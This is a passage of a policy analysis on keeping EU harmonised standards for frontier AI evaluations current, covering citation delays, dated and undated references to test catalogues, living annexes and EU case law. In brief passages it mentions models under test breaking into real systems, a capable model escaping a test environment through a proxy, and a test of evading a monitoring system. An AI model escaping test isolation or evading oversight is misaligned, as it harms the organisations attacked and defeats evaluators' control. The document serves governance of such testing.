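| EN 12196:2023, gymnastic horses and bucks | 27 April 2026 | Almost 28 months at least |

The digital passports are electronic records of a product's features, and the European Commission requested standards for them in 2024. The last two rows come from a single decision on consumer products (European Commission, 2026). Intertek's *EU Updates Harmonised Standards for Consumer Products Under the GPSR* lists the changes it made. Those products had also moved from an old safety directive to a new regulation, which may explain part of the wait. Four cases are weak evidence about the average wait, but the slow ones show that the system doesn't guarantee a quick citation. The high chair case also shows that an amendment can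 wait as long as a full edition.

The Commission has reasons to take its time reviewing standards. The *James Elliott* ruling made it responsible for checking that a standard matches the law. The Commission has since moved references to standards into the legislative series of the Official Journal and written guidance for the officials who verify them. It also uses a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should, among other things, leave no room for arbitrary choices and have reproducible tests. Approving a weak standard exposes the Commission to a legal challenge and gives every company that follows the standard a presumption of conformity it should not have.

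For the AI Act, the Commission does this work itself instead of relying on outside consultants. About a dozen officials had already taken part in the review of February 2025. This probably helps explain why EN 18286 needed only three months. In the debate on revising the 2012 regulation, ANEC suggested going further and giving the Commission a permanent assessment body with experts from several disciplines. The Commission proposed a replacement for that regulation in 2026.

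If the Commission always takes sixteen months to cite an amendment, finishing the draft a year earlier brings the citation forward by a year. But if a committee uses its new speed to revise more often, the newest edition will lack legal effect for more of the time. If a new edition comes out every *T* months and the Commission cites each one *C* months later, the newest edition lacks legal effect for a share *C*/*T* of the time, as long as *C* is smaller than *T*. With a delay of sixteen months and a new edition every two years, that is two thirds of the time. With a new edition every year it is all the time, because the next edition appears before the Commission has cited the last. Companies would then always have to choose between the text the experts recommend and the text that has legal effect. With a delay of three months, annual editions would put them in that position for only a quarter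 of the year.

The European Commission could shorten the delay by assessing a draft during the enquiry. Its *General FAQ* says that the review starts after publication. This makes sense in the normal procedure, because the working group may still change the text. But if CEN and CENELEC skip the vote and save the comments for the next version, the text in the enquiry is practically final, and the Commission could examine it at the same time as everyone else. It would need to find any defect before the enquiry closed, since the draft would otherwise have to go back and the time saved would be lost.

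### An urgent amendment on test environments

In July 2026, AI laboratories disclosed incidents in which models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations over the internet. Imagine that a cited European standard for frontier models had already existed, and that it required companies to test whether a model can attack computer systems. JTC 21 would have wanted to add a clause such as this one:

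"The provider shall carry out these tests only in an environment that has no connection to the live internet."

The committee needs an amendment rather than a corrigendum because the clause adds a new duty. In this example, the committee proposes the amendment at the beginning of August 2026, and the times for approval and drafting are guesses. On the normal route, the committee takes two months to approve the work item and six to draft the clause, and the later stages take as long as they did for EN 18286. On the accelerated route, approval takes one month, and a small group takes two months to write the clause and collect comments from the working group. A three-month enquiry follows, and then a month for ratification without a formal vote.

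| Step | Normal route | Accelerated route |
|---|---|---|
| Committee proposes the amendment | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Drafting starts | October 2026 | September 2026 |
| Enquiry opens | April 2027 | November 2026 |
| National bodies approve the text | November 2027 | February 2027 |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the amendment | December 2027 | March 2027 |
| Citation after 3 months, as for EN 18286 | March 2028 | June 2027 |
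| Citation after 16 months, as for high chairs | April 2029 | July 2028 |

The accelerated route saves nine months. Shorter drafting saves four, skipping the vote and the work on the comments saves another four, and quicker approval of the work item saves one. A slow citation more than cancels this gain, because the accelerated amendment then takes legal effect in July 2028, four months after the normal amendment with a quick citation. If the Commission assessed the text during the enquiry and needed only a month after adoption for its formal decision, the citation could come in April 2027, eight months after the proposal. That is probably close to the fastest the present system can amend a single sentence.

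An enquiry would probably expose a weakness even in this sentence. Many tests need software packages or web pages, so engineers often let the test environment fetch them through an intermediary server. A company could argue that such an environment has no internet connection of its own, although a capable model might get out through the intermediary. On the normal route, the working group could add a rule that companies must copy all the necessary files into the environment beforehand. On the accelerated route, that rule would go into the next version, which would also need a citation.

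The Commission might also hesitate over a requirement to isolate test environments, because it concerns how a company works. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the company or its resources. But the Commission has cited EN 18286, which deals almost entirely with how a company organises itself, so this should not be a serious obstacle.

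A company can isolate its tests before any of these dates, but its legal position depends on the old text until the amendment takes effect. Suppose the old text tells companies to test a model with the same tools that customers will get, and customers will get a model that can browse the web. A company that disconnects its tests from the internet no longer follows the cited clause exactly. It could lose the presumption of conformity for its evaluation and have to show that a simulated internet is just as good. A competitor that left its test environment connected would normally keep the presumption for the same tests until the amendment took effect.

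## Can a standard refer to an evaluation catalogue that someone else maintains?

JTC 21 and the Commission would need at least eight months to amend a single sentence of a cited standard. They could avoid many amendments if the standard, instead of naming tests, required companies to use an evaluation catalogue that another organisation keeps current. Such a catalogue lists tests for AI models, with their methods and version numbers. When a benchmark saturates, the maintainers can replace it within days, without an enquiry, a vote or a citation.

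Many standards already leave details to other documents. A standard for gravel may limit the sulphur content and leave the laboratory method to a separate standard on chemical tests. This is called a normative reference, and it makes the other document part of the standard's requirements. The European Commission's *Vademecum on European standardisation in support of Union legislation and policies* (2015), a guide for officials and standards bodies, treats normative references as an integral part of a harmonised standard. The referenced documents don't have to be harmonised standards, and the Commission need not have requested them. A standard could therefore refer to an AI evaluation catalogue in principle, but a lot depends on whether the reference includes a version number.

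### Two versions of one clause

Suppose a standard for frontier models contains one of these clauses:

- **Dated reference:** "The provider shall test the model with catalogue X, version 3.2."
- **Undated reference:** "The provider shall test the model with the current version of catalogue X."

If version 3.2 is current when the Commission cites the standard, both clauses initially require the same work. Six months later, the maintainers publish version 3.3. They have dropped a test that every model passes, added one on attacks against cloud servers, and doubled the number of attempts a model gets at each task. A company that finished its tests with version 3.2 the week before is about to release its model.

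With the dated reference, the company keeps its presumption of conformity, though an authority could still try to rebut that presumption with results from version 3.3. With the undated reference, the company no longer follows the standard and must repeat its tests or defend its old ones without the presumption. The Commission has not assessed version 3.3, and the company cannot learn from the Official Journal that its position has changed.

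The change could also favour companies. If the maintainers dropped their hardest test because it cost too much to run, every company would keep the presumption of conformity with a weaker set of tests. The Commission would have granted that legal benefit without seeing the weaker set.

The glass industry has used both dated and undated references. EN 14449:2005, a standard for laminated glass, refers to the 1998 editions of six test standards. Glass for Europe, a trade association, explains that new editions came out in 2011 but did not apply, because the Commission had not cited a revised EN 14449. Authorities and customers therefore could not demand test reports based on the new editions. Old tests probably do little harm for laminated glass, which changes slowly, but a gap of thirteen years between editions would make tests for frontier models worthless. The association also notes that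 many other European glass standards contain undated references, so the Commission prefers dated references but has never completely banned undated ones.

### What the Commission's guidance says

The Vademecum tells standards bodies to avoid undated references because they "may prevent references being published in the Official Journal". A footnote gives the reasons. If the other document changes, users who do not adapt at once lose the presumption of conformity. The Commission has no role in the change, because it cites only the standards, not the documents they refer to. Users cannot easily find out when the change starts to apply, and they get no transition period.

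Before European Commission officials cite a standard, they check whether it is free of undated normative references, which is one of the yes-or-no questions in the Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016). They then have to ask the same question of every document the standard refers to, and of every document those refer to in turn. A "no" usually stops the assessment. These checks would be awkward for an AI catalogue, because its tests rely on datasets and software packages that have their own versions.

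CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* allows reviewers to find a draft compliant, not compliant or conditionally compliant. They may use the conditional verdict only for problems with the dates of references to related standards.

The European Commission's current request for AI standards, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), does not mention undated references. But it notes that the standardisation organisations have agreed to follow the Vademecum's guidelines. It adds that references must be "clear and specific" and must identify everything the standard covers, and that committees should avoid chains of references.

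A bigger obstacle could be the request's rule that a clause which only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirements that standard addresses. The rule mentions only references to standards, but the Commission is unlikely to be more lenient towards a catalogue that no standards body has examined. A clause that only required companies to run catalogue X, even a specific version such as 3.2, would probably give them no presumption of conformity for their evaluations. The standard would have to set out the method itself, such as which abilities to test, which tools to use and how to score the results. It could then take the tasks from the catalogue.

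These rules apply to standards for high-risk systems, and the Commission could write looser ones into a future request for general-purpose models. The Vademecum and the checklist are the Commission's own guidance, so it can rewrite them without asking Parliament, but it has less freedom with the case law.

### Meroni and the limits on delegation

The oldest relevant case is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to keep down the price of imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and the Court of Justice annulled the decision that enforced it. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can review their use against objective criteria, but may not delegate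 wide discretion, because the outside body would then make the policy choices for which the institution is responsible.

The maintainers of a catalogue exercise hardly any discretion when they correct a wrong answer in a mathematics test, but they make a policy choice about acceptable risk when they decide that companies no longer need to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An undated reference would give legal effect to both kinds of change.

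It is debatable whether the *Meroni* rule applies to standards at all. Companies can comply with the AI Act without following a standard, so the Commission has arguably delegated no power. But following one creates a presumption that shifts the burden of proof, which is valuable enough that most companies will want it. The question came up again when the Court first had to decide whether it could interpret a harmonised standard. Medzmariashvili's commentary on that case, *Opening the ECJ’s Door to Harmonised European Standards*, discusses the legality of leaving rule-making to standards bodies.

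### James Elliott and the Commission's control

The case began when floors and ceilings cracked in a building in Ireland. The builder, James Elliott Construction, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier of the gravel, which contained the mineral pyrite. The gravel had to meet the Irish version of EN 13242:2002, a harmonised standard that limits sulphur. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law", because its provisions determine whether a product gets the presumption. The Court therefore had jurisdiction to interpret the standard.

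The judges acknowledged that a private organisation had written the text, but pointed out that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the drafting, and that the standard has legal effects only after the Commission publishes its reference. The most serious legal objection to undated references is that the maintainers of a catalogue could change the conditions for the presumption in later versions without Commission monitoring or prior publication.

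The Court was only deciding whether it had jurisdiction, and it did not say that the Commission must oversee every part of a harmonised standard. EN 13242 required companies to measure sulphur by the method in EN 1744-1:1998, which CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission, and the Court raised no objection. But the reference was dated, meaning that it specified the 1998 edition. The Commission could therefore read the sulphur method before it cited EN 13242, and the method could not change afterwards.

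*Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) rejects direct EU liability for harmonised standards, but separately examines the liability that may arise when the Commission assesses a standard and publishes its reference. Commission officials who cite a dated reference can at least show what they examined, while those who cite an undated one take responsibility for a decision about contents that nobody has written yet.

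### The cigarette cases and predictability

EU Directive 2014/40 limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires manufacturers to measure them using specified methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that these methods understate emissions, because the machines leave open the tiny holes in the filter that smokers cover with their fingers and lips. In 2018 the foundation and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch authorities to have filter cigarettes removed from the market if they exceeded the limits under a stricter method called "Canadian Intense".

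In its *Judgment in Case C-160/20 Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd and Others* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the reference to the ISO methods. EU lawmakers may refer to technical standards written by an outside body, but legal certainty requires the reference to be clear, precise and predictable in its effect, so that interested parties can work out their legal position.

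A dated reference to a catalogue easily passes this test. An undated one may be clear, since anyone can look up the current version, but its effect is hard to predict if nobody knows what the next version will contain. However, the tobacco directive cites the ISO standards by number without a year, and the Court accepted this, though in a dispute about publication rather than a change of edition. ISO also revises such standards rarely and by a vote of national bodies, whereas a few engineers might change a catalogue every month. The judgment therefore does not rule out undated references, but whether one is acceptable probably depends on how the catalogue changes.

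The foundation also complained that the tobacco industry had taken part in ISO's work, but the Court held that this alone did not invalidate the reference. AI companies could likewise help maintain a catalogue without automatically disqualifying it, though whether their involvement would be wise is a separate question.

### Who changes the catalogues

Several existing collections could serve as the catalogue in such a clause. They differ a lot in who controls them.

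Inspect Evals is an open collection of tests that run on software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which created the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Outside contributors can propose new tests and corrections, and the maintainers decide what to include. Most of the tests are other people's benchmarks, rewritten so that everyone can run them in the same way. The collection would suit a standard because its code and change history are public. But if an EU standard referred to whatever version is current, a British agency and its partners could change the conditions for a legal presumption in the EU, even though the UK is no longer a member.

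AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how often a chatbot gives harmful answers to prompts about subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, and MLCommons grades their systems on a hidden set. The consortium's members include large technology companies, so if a standard made an undated reference to AILuminate, companies subject to the AI Act could help rewrite the test that earns them the presumption of conformity. AILuminate also focuses more on the everyday safety of chatbots than on the extreme abilities that Article 55 mainly covers.

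The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has instead produced draft guidance on how to run automated benchmark evaluations and report the results. The guidance leaves the choice of tests open, so it is not a catalogue. A standard could refer to a fixed edition of it for several years, but two companies could still choose different tests for equivalent models.

The best evidence of how often a catalogue might change comes from two non-profits. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 in June, both for good reasons. If a European standard had contained undated references to both collections, companies' legal position would have changed twice in six months.

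### Tests that have to stay secret

Maintainers keep many of their test questions hidden so that models cannot train on them. Some questions are also dangerous to publish, such as those that test a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more infectious. But the public has a strong claim to read the texts that determine legal duties.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies that sell them. The Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because such standards form part of EU law and people must be able to find out what the law requires.

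The European Commission's final request for AI standards cites this ruling more cautiously than an earlier version did. Its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025) stated that if someone asked for access to the finished standards, "the access to the standard(s) has to be granted". The final request says only that the standards may be subject to access requests and recalls the Court's decision.

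In 2022 the Court held in the cigarette dispute that the unpublished ISO methods bound manufacturers, who could get them from national standards bodies, but not the general public. A second ruling in April 2026 went further and required access to be free, effective, unrestricted and non-discriminatory, according to Eunews (2026). If the public has such access, nobody can use another method to challenge a cigarette's conformity, even if the ISO methods do not appear in the Official Journal. The EU must pay for this access. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it does not affect copyright in standards.

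These rulings make it risky to hide anything a company needs to know to comply, but they may not require the maintainers to publish every question. A driving test has public rules and a public marking scheme, but the candidate does not learn the route in advance. The maintainers of a catalogue could similarly publish what it tests, how they select tasks, which tools the model gets, how they score the answers and a few examples, and keep the rest secret. No EU court has yet decided whether secret test items would count as part of the legal text. A court might well decide that they do if the score depends heavily on which items the maintainers choose.

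The Commission's own checks could also expose the sealed items, because the rules on public access apply to documents that EU institutions hold. If officials obtained copies to assess them, someone could ask for those too. The Commission could refuse on grounds of public security if the items concerned biological weapons, but it would have a weaker case for withholding ordinary programming tasks. Officials could reduce the risk by inspecting the items on the maintainers' computers without taking copies.

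Companies also cannot run a sealed test themselves, because they would see the questions. The maintainers or an independent laboratory would have to run it. A company's access to the presumption would then depend on the tester's schedule and fees. It would also matter who had already seen the questions. For example, OpenAI's exclusive access to part of FrontierMath would be hard to defend if the benchmark had legal effects and OpenAI's competitors had to take it too.

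### Tests that turn out to be faulty

Catalogue entries can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real programming problems. The model receives a bug report and the program's code and writes a fix, which automatic tests accept or reject. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024 after software developers removed faulty problems from a larger collection.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 coding benchmark problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. These 82 or more problems make up about one in six of the whole benchmark. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful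 measure of programming ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September. Epoch AI's corrections to FrontierMath Tier 4 affected a larger share of that benchmark, 19 of its 50 problems.

If a safety test rejects correct solutions, it makes a model look less dangerous than it is. Suppose a standard requires strict safeguards for any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A model solves 60%, but faulty tests reject a quarter of its correct solutions, so it scores 45%. The company releases it with light safeguards and is still presumed to comply with the law.

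A dated reference would keep pointing to the version of the catalogue that contains this fault. CEN and CENELEC could not fix this with a corrigendum, because the mistake would be in the catalogue, not the standard. They would need an amendment, followed by a new citation. The Vademecum advises standards bodies not to refer to clauses with known or alleged deficiencies, but that does not help if the deficiency is discovered after citation.

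The cigarette dispute shows how long a contested test method can stay in law. A study by the Dutch public health institute RIVM found that virtually all filter cigarettes on the Dutch market could exceed the limits under more intense testing, according to Courthouse News' *Cigarette showdown at EU court ends with a twist*. The Court nevertheless required everyone to use the ISO method. The AI Act is more flexible, because a harmonised standard is voluntary and an authority may rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence from a better test. But until the standard changed, the authority would have to do this separately for each company.

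The best argument for undated references is that the maintainers could correct faulty tests at once. A standard could keep some of this advantage by referring to "version 3.2, including published corrections". The maintainers could then repair wrong answers and remove defective tasks, but not add tests or change the difficulty. This follows the distinction in *Meroni*, because an outsider can check a correction against objective criteria. Under the Commission's checklist, the clause might still count as an undated reference, and even a correction can change a company's legal position. A model that solves 19 of 50 tasks scores 38%. If the maintainers remove seven faulty tasks that it had failed, it scores 44%. If stricter safeguards apply from 40%, the company would then need them for the same model. The standard would therefore also have to specify how long a company could rely on results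 from before the correction.

### Keeping a dated reference current

The committee could update the version number on a fixed schedule. Suppose it proposes an amendment once a year, on the day the maintainers publish a new version. How long the amendment takes to be cited then determines how old the tests are when companies use them.

| Route for the amendment | Time to citation | Age of the cited version |
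|---|---|---|
| Accelerated, with assessment during the enquiry | 8 months | 8 to 20 months |
| Accelerated, with citation as fast as for EN 18286 | 10 months | 10 to 22 months |
| Accelerated, with citation as slow as for high chairs | 23 months | 23 to 35 months |

The times come from the example of the urgent amendment on test environments. Updating a version number is easier than drafting a new clause, so the committee might save another month or two. But FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after fourteen months, and even on the fastest route companies would spend half of each year with a version more than fourteen months old. The advantage is that companies would know in advance when the reference was due to change, and the national standards bodies and the Commission would each approve every version.

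A schedule would also add work to a part of the process that industry already finds too slow. DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) attributes "critical bottlenecks" in the citation of standards to the procedures the Commission introduced after *James Elliott*. The Commission's request would have to stay valid for as long as the schedule ran. The current one expires on 28 February 2027, eighteen months after the deadline it set for the standards.

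The Commission could save time by approving each version of the catalogue itself. JTC 21 would write the method into the standard, and the Commission would publish in the Official Journal the version that companies had to use and its starting date. If the maintainers released a version every six months and the Commission took three months to approve it, the tests in force would be between three and nine months old. This procedure would restore the control and prior publication on which the Court relied in *James Elliott*.

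But the present rules offer no clear way to do this. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2012) lets the Commission cite standards, not catalogues, and allows only the national standardisation bodies to revise a requested standard. JTC 21 could not write "the version that the Commission has approved" either, because the Vademecum forbids normative references to legal acts. The checklist allows the Commission to cite a standard with a notice about which legal requirements the standard satisfies. The Commission might try to name the catalogue version in such a notice and replace the notice for each new version, but this would go beyond the notice's purpose, which is to explain the limits of a standard. Clear authority would probably require a change to the law. The Commission would also need staff who could find faults like those in SWE-bench Verified,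 which were missed by developers hired specifically to look for them.

Public methods with hidden test tasks would reduce the need for new versions. The standard would cite a dated version of the method, and the text would stay the same for years while the maintainers regularly replaced the hidden tasks under published rules. For a test of hacking ability, the rules could require tasks based on recent software vulnerabilities.

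However, a new set of tasks may be harder or easier than the last, which may partly explain why Astra did so much worse on the newer version of ExploitBench. The maintainers would have to run a few older models on both the old and new tasks and adjust the pass mark for the difference. An independent auditor should check each set before use, and the maintainers could publish the old tasks after replacing them, so that companies could contest their results. Even with these precautions, the method would eventually stop working. A test built around known software vulnerabilities cannot show whether a model can find new ones, and adding a test of that ability to the catalogue would mean changing the method, which would require a new version, an amendment and another citation.

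## Can the fast-changing part sit in an annex that is updated separately?

A living annex is a part of a standard, or a document attached to it, that maintainers update on a separate schedule. The core standard would contain lasting duties, such as identifying risks and recording tests, and the annex would contain the test methods. When a method stopped working, the maintainers would replace its entry without changing the core. The annex's legal form determines who may change an entry and whether a company that follows the new entry gets the presumption of conformity.

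### Four legal forms

| Form | Who changes it | What a change gives companies |
|---|---|---|
| Normative annex, which contains requirements | The national standardisation bodies, by amendment | A presumption, once the Commission has cited the amendment |
| Separate document that the standard refers to | Whoever maintains the document | Nothing until an amendment updates a dated reference; an immediate change in what they must do if the reference is undated and the Commission has cited it anyway |
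| Informative annex, which contains only guidance | The committee | Better advice, but no presumption |
| List that a public authority adopts | The authority | Whatever legal effect the law attaches to the list |

Putting the fast-changing part in a normative annex would not make it faster to update. Even if CEN and CENELEC sold the annex as a separate file, a new entry would go through the same enquiry and citation as any other clause, which takes at least eight months. Changes to an informative annex don't have to wait for the Commission, because companies are free to ignore it. But as long as the annex is part of the standard, changing it still means amending the standard, so a committee that wants to update its advice every few months would do better to publish a separate guide.

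No legal form can let experts update an annex freely, give companies the presumption as soon as an update appears, and let a public authority control what earns it, all at the same time. If the authority examines an update before it takes effect, the experts have to wait. If the update takes effect at once, the authority can only object after companies have started to rely on it. If experts publish first and the presumption comes only after an examination, companies have to do without it in the meantime. The authority can shorten its examination. It can also approve in advance a rule for replacing entries, such as one for choosing new hidden test tasks, but it then controls only the rule and not each task.

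### Thirty-one changes to one annex

The US government has used separately updated annexes for more than twenty years. FIPS 140-2 is its standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. NIST published the standard in May 2001 and last changed its text in December 2002. It kept the lists of approved methods in annexes, published as separate files (NIST, 2001).

The revision log in NIST's *Annex A* (2017), which still had the word "Draft" on its cover, lists 31 dated changes between May 2002 and May 2017, about two a year. They came irregularly, with three within four weeks in early 2016 but none for twenty months between 2012 and 2014. Some only repaired web links, while others affected what vendors could sell to the government. In May 2007, for example, NIST removed DES, a cipher from the 1970s.

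NIST approves these changes itself. Most entries point to a document that NIST has already published, usually after public comment, so adding one to the annex is close to clerical work. Few test methods for frontier models have been through a similar process. An AI annex would therefore need a public process for reviewing the methods, or its maintainers would have to examine them from scratch.

The annexes have a strong legal effect. Independent laboratories test modules against the standard, and federal agencies in the United States and Canada accept passing modules for protecting sensitive information. If NIST removed a method without warning, a vendor could lose years of work. In June 2009, NIST replaced an edition of its digital signature standard in the annex with the next edition. It restored the old edition 33 days later, to stay until vendors had completed the transition, and didn't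 permanently delete it until January 2016.

NIST now publishes a table of transitions with two dates for many of the methods it retires. After the first date, vendors can no longer submit new modules that rely on the method. On the second, NIST moves existing modules with that method to a historical list. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems but should not put them in new ones. For some older ways of agreeing on a secret key, the dates were 31 December 2020 and 1 July 2022. The second was originally 1 January 2022, but NIST postponed it by six months in May 2021, according to its *Implementation Guidance Announcements*. When NIST adds a test for a method, vendors usually have three to six months before they must use the test.

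The current standard, FIPS 140-3, refers to a fixed edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which has its own annex of approved methods. NIST replaces that annex with its own list, SP 800-140C. *Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)-Approved Security Functions* (Calis, 2023) moved the list to a website. The formal publication now contains little more than a link and a rule that bars every method not on the list.

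NIST's *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods* gives speed as the reason for the move. Under the old arrangement, NIST took nineteen months to list a signature method it had published in October 2020. After the move, in August 2024, it listed two new signature standards on the day it published them. But updates have not become more frequent. The change log in NIST's *SP 800-140C* has only five entries between the move in July 2023 and June 2026. One records the removal of a document that NIST had added 23 days earlier, and the log gives no reason.

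### The EU's own living annex

The European Commission already maintains a similar annex for cybersecurity. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EUCC, a scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators must apply the "state-of-the-art documents" listed in the regulation's Annex I. One of these explains how to rate the difficulty of attacking a smart card, and it plays much the same role as a test method for a frontier model.

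The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, which brings together national authorities, endorses a document. The Commission then adds it to the annex by implementing act, after a committee of member states gives its opinion. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the documents on its website. The Commission has updated the annex twice.

| Step | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
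| Draft open for comments | 20 September 2024 | 4 August 2025 |
| Comments close | 18 October 2024 | 3 October 2025 |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 19 December 2024 | 9 December 2025 |
| Entry into force | 8 January 2025 | 29 December 2025 |

The dates for the first draft come from Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2024/3144*, an entry on a Norwegian website that tracks EU law. The dates for the second come from the European Commission's notice of its *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025). Both updates took less than five months from draft to legal effect, whereas updating a sentence in a harmonised standard takes at least eight. The comparison is a little unfair to the standards bodies, because the eight months include drafting, while experts had probably written most of the EUCC documents before the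 Commission published its draft.

The Commission needed two attempts to get the rule on versions right. The original annex listed the documents without version numbers, as Europalov shows, although the Commission tells standards bodies in its own guide to avoid undated references. The first update added the numbers before the scheme began to apply in February 2025. But under that update, new documents would normally apply from the same day as the update itself, so the requirements for a product could change halfway through its evaluation.

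The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) fixed this in the second update. New versions now normally apply only to certifications that start after the update takes effect, because a change midway could disrupt the evaluation and delay the certificate. The update also set cutoff dates for using a document that helps evaluators move from an old edition of the underlying criteria to a new one. Evaluators may use it for two sets of product requirements if the certification started before 1 October 2026. For a third set, the cutoff is 29 December 2025, because an updated version of those requirements was already available.

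### Codes, guidance and buildings

ISO lets maintenance agencies update some of its code lists. For ISO 4217, which defines currency codes such as EUR, the agency is the Swiss financial company SIX. When Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023, SIX could retire the code for the kuna without asking ISO's members to vote on a new edition. SIX publishes such changes a few times a year, normally with the date they take effect. The changes have no legal effect, but banks follow them because their payments might otherwise fail. The arrangement works because the agency has very little to decide. Croatia chose to abolish the kuna, and SIX only had to record the change. The maintainers of an AI annex would have to judge whether a test still measures a dangerous ability, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

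BSI has a format, BSI Flex, for subjects that change quickly. Experts draft a first version, the public comments on it, and BSI publishes numbered versions that can follow each other within months. BSI used the format for guidance on safe working during the COVID-19 pandemic. The interval between versions is not fixed, and companies learn of a coming change mainly from the consultation. A BSI Flex gives no presumption of conformity under EU law, so it resembles the separate guide that JTC 21 could publish alongside a standard.

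ASHRAE, an American engineering society, writes standards for heating, cooling and energy use in buildings. Under its *Continuous Maintenance Procedures*, anyone may propose a change at any time, and the committee can make small changes through addenda instead of reissuing the whole standard. The committee considers each proposal within thirteen months and tells the proposer its decision. How often a standard changes therefore depends on the proposals it receives. ES Magazine listed a 45-day public review of several addenda in 2015. ASHRAE (2021), an addendum to the standard on energy efficiency in existing buildings, needed approval from three organisations, including the American National Standards Institute. An addendum becomes part of the standard, but whether a builder has to follow it depends on the local building code. The European equivalent would be a normative annex with regular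 amendments. ASHRAE's method would let outsiders propose changes and get a reply, but companies would still have to wait for each amendment to be cited.

### A sample annex for frontier models

Suppose JTC 21 writes a core standard that requires a provider to test its model for each systemic risk using a method listed in the annex. The core also specifies how to record the results and who in the company is responsible for them. The annex might then look like this (the entries and dates are invented).

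| Risk | Test method | Version | Opens | Closes to new assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Turn recently disclosed software vulnerabilities into working attacks, with safeguards off | 1 | 1 January 2030 | 30 September 2030 |
| Cyber attacks | As version 1, and also find vulnerabilities that nobody has disclosed | 2 | 1 July 2030 | 31 March 2031 |
| Biological weapons | Compare how well novices plan laboratory work with and without the model | 1 | 1 January 2030 | 31 March 2031 |
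| Evading oversight | Try to complete a forbidden task without alerting a monitoring system | 1 | 1 January 2030 | 30 September 2030 |

A rule in the core decides which version governs an assessment:

"The provider shall register each assessment before it begins and shall use a version that is open on that day. The registration lapses after three months."

A company that registers a cyber assessment on 20 September 2030 may choose version 1 and has until 20 December to finish. One that registers on 1 October must use version 2. The idea comes from the EUCC, where certification has a natural starting point. Providers of general-purpose models don't apply for a certificate, so without a register a company could claim that it had started an assessment just before a change it wanted to avoid. The AI Office could keep the register and record which model the company is testing.

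Between July and September 2030, companies can choose between two cyber tests. Some would be tempted to run both privately and register the one that makes their model look safer. The core could require them to report every result from either test. An authority would find it hard to discover a withheld result, but the company would at least be breaking an explicit rule.

The end dates force the maintainers to act. If they neither renew nor replace an entry, it closes, and companies can no longer get the presumption for their evaluation of that risk. This is harsh on companies that did nothing wrong, so the rules should let the Commission extend an entry once, by at most six months. NIST's postponement in 2021 suggests the Commission would occasionally need to do so.

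Under current law, the annex would have to be normative, and the Commission would have to cite an amendment for each update. A list that the Commission adopts on a proposal from JTC 21 would probably work better. The EUCC is based on an explicit power in the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and the AI Act would need a similar one.

With an update every six months and the five months that the slower EUCC update took, the timing for one version would be as follows:

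- The maintainers finish the method and publish the draft in month 0.
- The version opens in month 5.
- Its successor opens in month 11.
- The old version closes to new assessments in month 14.
- The last registered assessments end in month 17.

Most companies would therefore use methods between five and fourteen months old. The three-month overlap and the three months for finishing a registered assessment protect companies from sudden changes, but they can add as much as six months to the age of the tests. Without them, no method in use would be older than eleven months. This is probably acceptable for methods, which usually last a few years, but it would often be too slow for a named benchmark. The annex should therefore describe methods and leave the tasks to a catalogue with its own rules for replacement.

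### How the design answers the five questions

The sample annex is clearest about which version applies on a given day. The table and the register show this, and a judge could check both years later. The companies' position after a change is also clearer than under the present rules, because a registered assessment keeps its version and everybody else has a three-month overlap. However, a rule about assessments cannot settle what a new version means for a model already on the market.

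Companies would get reasonable notice, seeing a draft about five months before a new version opened and eight months before they had to use it. Some of that notice is worth little, because the Commission may change the draft after the comments. An engineering team that started building the test environment early might have to rebuild parts of it.

The text would be easier to access than a harmonised standard, because the Official Journal is free to read and the Commission could publish the methods online, as ENISA does for the EUCC. Companies would normally still have to pay for the core standard, and they could not see the hidden tasks.

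Formally, the Commission adopts the list after a committee of member states has given its opinion. But few national officials will be able to judge whether a test for evading oversight still works, so they will tend to accept what the experts propose. In practice, much of the power would lie with whoever drafts the entries.

### Would the annex become the real standard?

Complying with the core of the sample standard would cost companies little by itself. Nearly all the expensive work, and nearly everything that affects how dangerous a model appears, would depend on the annex. A critic could fairly object that the annex would then be the real standard, written by fewer people and with less scrutiny.

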